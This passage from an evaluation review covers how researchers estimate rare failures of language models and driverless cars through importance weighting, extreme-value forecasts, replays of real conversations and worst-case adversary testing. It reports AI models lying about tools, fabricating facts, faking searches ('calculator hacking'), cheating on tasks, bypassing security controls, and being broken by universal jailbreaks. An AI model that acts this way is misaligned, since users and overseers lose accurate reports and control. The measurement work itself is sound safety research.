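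This check covers only the more common failures, because ten thousand plain answers can't confirm a probability far below 1 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which the plain answers contained no failure. The method's estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 therefore rests on the weighting alone.

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of the 25 rewordings, which had essentially the same meaning. A typical rewording changes the probability less, but an estimate for one wording is still a poor guide to how a model handles the request in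 general.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. It estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, so the judge's errors also affect the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and fixed lists of prompts. They say that extending the work with a model of what ordinary users ask would be extremely valuable.

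### Sampling without a separate proposal

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes every answer from the original model and changes only which unfinished answers the model continues. Researchers first developed the technique for physical simulations.

Suppose the model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, 98 look harmless and 2 look like they might turn toxic. The program copies the 2 suspicious beginnings until there are 50 and randomly thins the harmless ones to 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so each suspicious beginning now has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The model then continues all 100. If 5 of the suspicious answers turn toxic after this single round of sorting, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. At that rate, 100 answers sampled without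 sorting would usually include no toxic ones. In a full run, the program repeats the sorting at later checkpoints.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the unfinished answers, but poor sorting makes it less precise. Their best versions sort by the model's activations at first, when the few words written so far reveal little, and later by the judge's score.

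The gains were modest in the paper's main example, where a small model continued a children's story and turned toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. For the same precision as plain sampling, the best setting needed a little under half as many answers, while sorting by the judge's score alone needed about 2.6 times as many. The spread reported for Angell and colleagues' method implies that it was also less efficient than plain sampling on this prompt. This comparison comes from a rival group and conflicts with the savings Angell and colleagues found on other prompts and models, so the efficiency of both methods probably depends heavily on the prompt and settings.

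Liu and colleagues also report that their best estimates came within 1% to 5% of the reference value. But that value has a standard error of about 28%, because it came from about a million plain answers, of which only about 13 can have been toxic. The smaller spread between runs is therefore better evidence for the method than this close agreement.

The advantage is clearer when the definition of failure changes. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the answers, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. New estimates from their existing answers were within about 2% of the reference in the better settings, while the estimate from answers generated with Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. A model variant built to produce one kind of failure may almost never produce the kinds that a wider definition adds.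 Testers who expect to revise their judge therefore have a reason to sample from the original model.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to predict how a model will behave on more prompts than anyone can test. If every answer in a test is harmless, the result looks the same whether the worst prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Measuring the probabilities shows how close the prompts came to causing a failure and how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

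They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi(x)=-\ln\!\big(-\ln e(x)\big),$$

which is higher for more dangerous prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the share of prompts above a high score falls roughly exponentially. If $S(\psi)$ is that share,

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts, $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$. It follows that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln e$ by the same factor.

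For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls to two thirds of its value, from 6 to 4, and it should fall by the same factor with each further tenfold reduction in the fraction of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
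|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the second measurement had been about 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6.4%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

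For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided them into small test sets and large "deployment" sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader summary of forecasts for the worst prompt, the share was 72%.

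Forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 90,000 were off by an average of 1.2 powers of ten. If 86% of those forecasts were also within one power of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 2.5 powers on average, a factor of about 300. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimates are the safer error, but they could still lead a developer to work on the wrong problem.

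Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace the fixed sentence and would take less compute than repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. It worked well, but rewordings of the same requests appear to have been in both groups, which would make the test fairly easy.

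Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed red-teaming budget on many prompts from a cheap attacker or fewer from an expensive one. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast requires the straight line through the ten points to hold out to the size of the deployment, and that it doesn't hold for scores with a bell-curve, lognormal, Pareto or bounded tail. The forecast is too high for a bell curve, because high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low for a Pareto tail, because they become rare more slowly. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. In the example above, the prediction that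 one prompt in about 2.4 billion would cause a failure more than half the time lies more than six orders of magnitude beyond the test.

The method also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one generator wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and that users may start using it for new purposes. A forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000 therefore predicts only the effect of more prompts of the same kind.

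### What remains to be supplied

Together, these methods largely solve the problem of rare answers, at least for testers with access to the model and a reliable judge. Once someone has chosen a distribution of prompts, testers can also use these methods to estimate the effect of rare prompts on small models and to forecast it for larger numbers of prompts.

The rewording experiment shows how much the estimated failure rate depends on that choice. Phi-4 answered the same request harmfully about once in a million attempts in one wording and 19% of the time in another. Suppose users choose only between these two wordings. If one user in 1,000 chooses the second, the overall failure rate for this request is about 190 in a million. If one in 100,000 does, it is about 3 in a million. Testers could measure both elicitation probabilities perfectly and still not know which rate is right, because the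 two rates differ only in how often users choose the second wording.

Testers can always make a narrower claim by treating an automated attacker as the input distribution, as Jones and colleagues did with their prompt generator. If the attacker's settings stay fixed, testers can sample new prompts from it, estimate each prompt's elicitation probability and forecast the worst result from 100 times as many prompts. This would give them a failure rate for that attacker with a meaningful margin of error, which could show whether a new version of the model resists the attacker better than the old one. To convert it into a rate for ordinary users, testers would need to know how often those users send similar prompts, and the most obvious source is records of real conversations.

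## Using real conversations as a substitute for an exposure model

A developer whose chatbot is already in use has records of what people ask it. These records supply a sample from $p(x)$, so the developer can do plain random testing without a formula for $p(x)$. If a new model writes one answer to each of $N$ randomly chosen past conversations, the share of failures estimates $P_{\text{fail}}$. One answer per conversation is enough because chance differences between answers average out along with differences between prompts.

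The records are much less useful for weighting prompts generated by a search, because almost none of these prompts match a past message word for word.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed deployment simulation on this basis. It has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
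2. The new model writes the next answer. If a user once asked for a recipe and then asked what the ingredients would cost, the new model sees the old model's recipe and answers the question about cost.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions for each. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
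5. After the release, the same graders score real answers from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Fixing the grader's instructions before the release prevents anyone from changing the definition of a failure to fit the outcome. But the same grader produces both the predicted and observed rates, so a close match does not show that either is correct. If the grader wrongly flags the same kinds of harmless answers in both samples, both rates will be too high and the forecast will still look accurate.

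The method simulates only one answer, so it misses how the new model would have affected the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

The missing user reply also makes the audit harder, because a judge has to recognise a fault from the simulated answer alone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes model judges that search real conversations for signs that the user became unhappy, then work out whether the chatbot was responsible. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the chatbot wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the problem became apparent only when the user reported losing all their data.

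### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished work. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, revised them after the release when they improved the simulation, and only then looked at the real rates.

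Across 60 forecasts, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which a forecaster could learn from the previous model's rates.

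The previous model's rates are therefore the obvious comparison. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
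| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a sharp fall in the rate, which instead tripled.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes, but the results did not support it. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$). The score measures the probability each forecast assigned to the observed number of failures, so errors on common behaviours count most. The forecasts' gain on lying about tools roughly offset their loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

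An earlier version of the analysis had put the forecasts slightly, but not significantly, ahead of the assumption of no change. The researchers then found that they had miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made that assumption look much worse than it was.

The forecasts did better where rates changed. They were more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the forecasts, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11 cases, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Still, developers worry most about large changes, which can't be predicted from the old rates alone. In the retrospective analysis, the audit would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it to users.

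### Conversations or simulator

A forecast can fail because users of the new model ask different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, collected after the release. If $r(5.4\to5.2)$ is its failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r_{\text{real}}}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r_{\text{real}}}.$$

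The first factor on the right is the effect of using old conversations, and the second is the effect of an unrealistic simulation. The two effects can partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from inaccuracies in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected. Past conversations were therefore a fairly good substitute for an exposure model, at least between two versions of the same chatbot a few months apart. Estimating crash rates also requires an accurate simulator.

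OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reduces the problem by comparing two simulations. It replays the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a distortion that affects both models equally cancels out of the predicted change. One prediction was that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Those figures measure how realistic the simulation is and exclude any change in what users ask.

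The card also reports that nobody could fairly check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation software had changed too much in the meantime. This check is the fifth step, and without it the method is only an educated guess.

### From selected prompts to a real rate

OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test set consists of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. As in the output of a search, failures are far more common in this set than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tried to convert its results into real failure rates. Their attempt is the closest there is to a direct test of whether testers can reweight a failure-heavy sample without an exposure model.

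They did not weight individual prompts. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales,

$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta,$$

where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the selected prompts and $q$ is its real failure rate. They had three earlier models to fit it to, then entered GPT-5.4's test result to predict its real rate.

The data for hateful content show why this is difficult.

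| Model | Failures on selected prompts | Real failures per 100,000 answers | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |

The factor by which the test exaggerated the real rate varied almost ninefold between models, so a tester can't estimate the real rate by dividing the test rate by a constant. Fitting a line to the first three rows gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.16, so tripling the test rate raises the predicted real rate by only about 19%. The prediction for GPT-5.4 was 18.6 per 100,000, less than half the real rate. For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the published rates give a negative $\alpha$, so a higher test rate predicts a lower real rate.

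The test result and the real rate can diverge because they average over different prompts. Let $s(x)$ be the distribution of the selected prompts. The test measures $\sum_x s(x)e(x)$, and the real rate is $\sum_x p(x)e(x)$. A single line per category can link them only if a new model's behaviour on the selected prompts changes in step with its behaviour on all the others. For non-violent wrongdoing, failures on the selected prompts dropped from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4. The line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate only fell from 13.2 to 11.4.

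Deployment simulation gave the better estimate for six of the nine categories. Its lead in average score was barely significant ($p=0.047$) after the researchers corrected an error in the selected-prompt estimates, compared with $p=0.006$ before. They made the correction after seeing the real rates, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

An easier test was to predict whether a rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the selected prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the selected prompts concerned extremism, where no prompt in the set had produced a failure from any of the four models, so the test could not detect a change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7.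 Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the selected prompts in 16.

This is modest evidence that a random sample of conversations beats a converted sample of difficult ones. It is stronger evidence that the conversion is unreliable, since the factor varied so much between models. Real users had sent every selected prompt, so a conversion may do worse for prompts that a search invents, although nobody in this study tried it. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models with its own graders, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without the conversations.

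### How much zero failures can prove

If a failure has probability $r$ per answer, the probability of seeing none in $N$ independent answers is $(1-r)^N$, or about $e^{-rN}$. Setting this to 5% gives $rN=\ln 20\approx3$. So after $N$ answers without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that

$$r<\frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 200,000 answers and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 in 100,000. At that rate, a chatbot that writes 100 million answers a day would fail 1,500 times a day. The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles to 3 in 100,000.

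OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case. Estimates of rates somewhat above this are still rough. For GPT-5.4, the extremism forecast was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three flagged answers in a sample of about 200,000, while the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

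Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4 would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 answers, this gave a detection threshold of 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three. The audit found nothing new. The assumption of perfect recognition has little support so far, because the audit has been tried on only one new failure, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

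A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. The correction is ordinary importance weighting, which needs no formula for $p(x)$ because the developer can count how many past conversations fall into each group. The Challenging Prompts can't be corrected this way because they weren't sampled with known probabilities. Methods that extrapolate from elicitation probabilities could also estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in the sample, if their assumptions hold.

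### A public stand-in

Outside testers don't have access to ChatGPT's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. People who know that others will read their messages may avoid sensitive subjects. Many of the conversations are also very short, and about 3% of a sample contained only a greeting.

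Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of how often each behaviour occurs differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

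Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Given that the prompts were two to three years old, this is surprisingly good for telling rare failures from common ones, but too imprecise for most decisions about a single category. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although two other models had written the original responses.

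Outsiders are also handicapped because companies usually hide a model's written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, since a grader that can't see a model's doubts can hardly tell that the model is hiding them.

Predictions from WildChat were much worse for six behaviours related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6, since these are six of the eight misalignment categories behind that average. The larger figure may refer to absolute differences in rates, which tend to be larger for common behaviours. Predictions for the six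 were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear. It may arise because few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.

The researchers then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri's simulated audits for serious misbehaviour. Of the 55 possible pairs of these models, 53 were ranked in the same order by both methods.

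Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about serious misbehaviour. They don't know which is right. Release dates may also contribute to it, since scores on both measures followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve with newer models will produce similar rankings.

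The judge could also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Whichever explanation is correct, the agreement is only in how the models rank. Petri scores and WildChat rates can put eleven models in the same order even if neither shows how often the models fail in use.

### Agents and their tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and those files have changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

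Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This tool simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. To test its realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. If GPT-5.4 could not distinguish them, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

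OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The graders flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for severe misbehaviour, such as bypassing a security control, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A gap of that size on the same tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, so the replays were less convincing than those of ordinary chat. This comparison is imperfect because several models produced the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still did better.

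Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 5.5 in 100,000 tasks. The card describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, because employees' coding tasks differ from customers'.

### Missing users and new uses

Privacy rules determine whose conversations a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects to the models directly, as well as, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files.

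The check after release used the same filter as the forecast, so it can't reveal an error caused by the filter. Suppose the filter excludes 30% of all conversations, and these lead to failures three times as often as the rest. The true overall rate would then be 1.6 times the measured one, even if the forecast and the check agreed perfectly. Such a difference is plausible because people may well choose a temporary chat when the subject is sensitive, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure it.

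Use also changes over time. In the study, typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments, so its cause is uncertain. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

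Records of old conversations contain no examples of a use that did not exist yet. Suppose a new model can book travel, bookings soon make up 2% of conversations, and one booking in 1,000 goes badly wrong. This adds 2 failures per 100,000 conversations, but a replay of last month's records would show none of them, no matter how many conversations the developer included or how it weighted them. The developer could release the feature to a small group and replay their conversations, but early users may ask for different things than later users.

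## Weighting by natural frequency or assuming a worst-case adversary

Records of past use mostly cover people who wanted the system to work. Some people deliberately choose inputs to make it fail, and how much a rare failure matters depends on whether testers plan for these people.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ leads to a failure. For a prompt this is the elicitation probability, and in a driving simulation that repeats exactly it is 0 or 1. Weighting by natural frequency gives the number of failures to expect in $N$ uses:

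$$N\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)].$$

Assuming a worst-case adversary gives

$$\max_{x\in A} f(x),$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs that the adversary can reach. This formula doesn't contain $p$, so it needs no exposure model.

Suppose a prompt has a natural frequency of $10^{-12}$ and an elicitation probability of 0.5. The expected number of failures it causes in a billion conversations is $10^9\times10^{-12}\times0.5=0.0005$, so a developer who weights failures by frequency would ignore it. But someone who knows the prompt and sends it 20 times will almost certainly elicit the failure at least once, since the chance that none of the 20 attempts works is about one in a million.

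A search can only give a lower bound on the maximum, because there may be a worse prompt that it didn't find.

### The case for natural frequency

Most road users are not trying to make an automated car crash. A driver who cuts in doesn't look for the exact gap that the car handles worst. Without an adversary, the number of people hurt depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, and engineers should work on the defects that do the most harm. Suppose one defect causes a crash once in 100,000 trips and another once in 10 billion. Over 100 million trips, the first causes about 1,000 crashes and the second probably causes none. Under the worst-case standard, the two are equally bad because each makes a crash certain in some situation.

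Ordinary situations also matter more than a list of found failures might suggest. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Frequency weighting can account for severe harm, so severity alone is not a reason to abandon it. Testers can multiply each failure by the harm it does, $h(x)$, and estimate $N\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)h(x)]$. A failure that is a million times rarer than another but does ten million times as much harm then counts ten times as much.

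### How attackers change the distribution

The stronger objection is that $p$ can change in response to $f$. If a thousand people read about the prompt in the example and each sends it once, its frequency in the next billion conversations rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.0005 to 500. The developer's estimate of $p$ may have been accurate when it was made.

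An exposure model can include attackers as a share $\alpha$ of all users:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{attack}}(x).$$

However, developers rarely have a good estimate of $\alpha$, and both $\alpha$ and $p_{\text{attack}}$ depend on the system's weaknesses. When a developer fixes one weakness, attackers move to the next, so records of attacks on an old model poorly predict attacks on a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, expects that new methods of evasion will emerge after a model's release and that more people will try them.

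An attacker refused by one model can also take the same request to another, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI points out in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The worst case therefore depends on whichever model on the market is most vulnerable to that request.

### Driving standards that disregard frequency

Deliberate behaviour matters on the road too. Someone who wants to hold up a driverless taxi can stand in front of it, and pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may step out more readily. Recordings of human-driven traffic don't capture this behaviour.

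Regulators also expect cars to handle some situations, however rare. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, describes the duty as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. A child running out between parked cars is foreseeable even on a street where it happens once in ten years. On this reading, a manufacturer couldn't excuse a car that hits the child on the grounds that such events are rare.

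The draft regulations depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### A licensing test and a crash-rate test

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan combine both approaches in their Driver Licensing Test, which has 14 scenarios, such as following a car or meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In the cut-in scenario, each test case fixes the other vehicle's distance and relative speed when it starts to change lanes. The researchers calculate how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision and compare this with how hard people brake in recorded cut-ins. They leave out cases that need almost no braking and cases that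 need more than the recorded drivers ever achieved. From the rest, they choose a higher share of difficult cases than occurs in ordinary traffic.

The traffic data therefore determine which cases are fair to include, but common cases get no extra weight. The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails the whole scenario. In effect, the researchers check whether the maximum of $f(x)$ over the fair cases is zero.

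The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate from weighted simulations of ordinary traffic. Its dangerous events come from human error, so it doesn't cover people who deliberately interfere with the car.

Autoware.Universe, a version of the Autoware driving system, did badly on both tests. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It collided in all 51 cases where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, and in 26 of the 33 where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver.

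A better car could pass the crash-rate test but fail the licensing test because of a defect that barely changes its crash rate. Suppose oncoming vehicles drift into the car's lane once in 10 million miles, and the car hits every one of them. This adds 0.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a human average of 3. Conversely, the simulated traffic exposed a fault that the researchers consider hard to find with fixed scenarios. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle entered at a particular position relative to it. Its developers fixed the fault after receiving the report.

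In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) revise their earlier assessment and rename the licensing test the Behavioral Competency Test. The test aims to certify, at a stated level of confidence, that the car avoids collisions throughout a scenario. They state that it does not sample cases by how often they occur or estimate a crash rate. They assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that this holds over a smaller range for harder cases. They then choose enough cases to reach the confidence they want. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the resulting confidence depends on a value they assumed rather than measured.

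*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware again passed 6 of 14, with the same crash rate, but that four individual verdicts changed.

| Scenario | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Vehicle drifts over from a lane in the same direction | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
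| Car turns left across traffic | Passed all 53 cases | Failed, with a collision rate of 2.6% over 91 cases |
| Car merges into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Failed, with a collision rate of 6.7% over 40 cases |

The new way of choosing cases probably explains part of the difference. When a single collision decides the verdict, changing a few cases can reverse it, whereas the same change would shift an average only slightly.

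A test that counts only collisions also favours excessive caution. Autoware passed the cut-in scenario in the 2026 version but overreacted in 81% of cases, so Liu and colleagues report both how cautiously it drove and whether it crashed. Braking too hard can cause a rear-end collision. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would pass any worst-case test for harmful answers but be useless.

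### Language model failures without an attacker

Many language model failures happen without an attacker. An assistant may say that it has finished a task when it hasn't, or invent a source. Ordinary users don't want these failures and usually don't know which requests cause them. The harm from these failures depends mainly on how often they occur, which developers can estimate by replaying past conversations. Models also break rules unprompted in tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models on cybersecurity tasks, though these rates don't carry over to everyday use.

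An assistant with a well-meaning user may still face an attacker if it reads web pages or emails, since someone else may have written them to mislead it. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. This amounts to setting $f(x)=1$ and reducing $h(x)$. For example, a company might let an assistant draft payments but require an employee to approve them. The safety of that arrangement depends on the employee noticing a bad payment, but not on anyone's estimate of how often the model fails.

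### An adversary with limited skill, time and access

If a sufficiently skilled attacker can always succeed, the worst-case standard gives every language model the same result, so it can't be used to compare them. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

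Testers can learn more by limiting the adversary. They specify the attacker's knowledge, time, money and type of access, then measure how much effort a successful attack takes. In one comparison, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Both models would count as broken under the worst-case standard, although the later one took about 40 times as long to break. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

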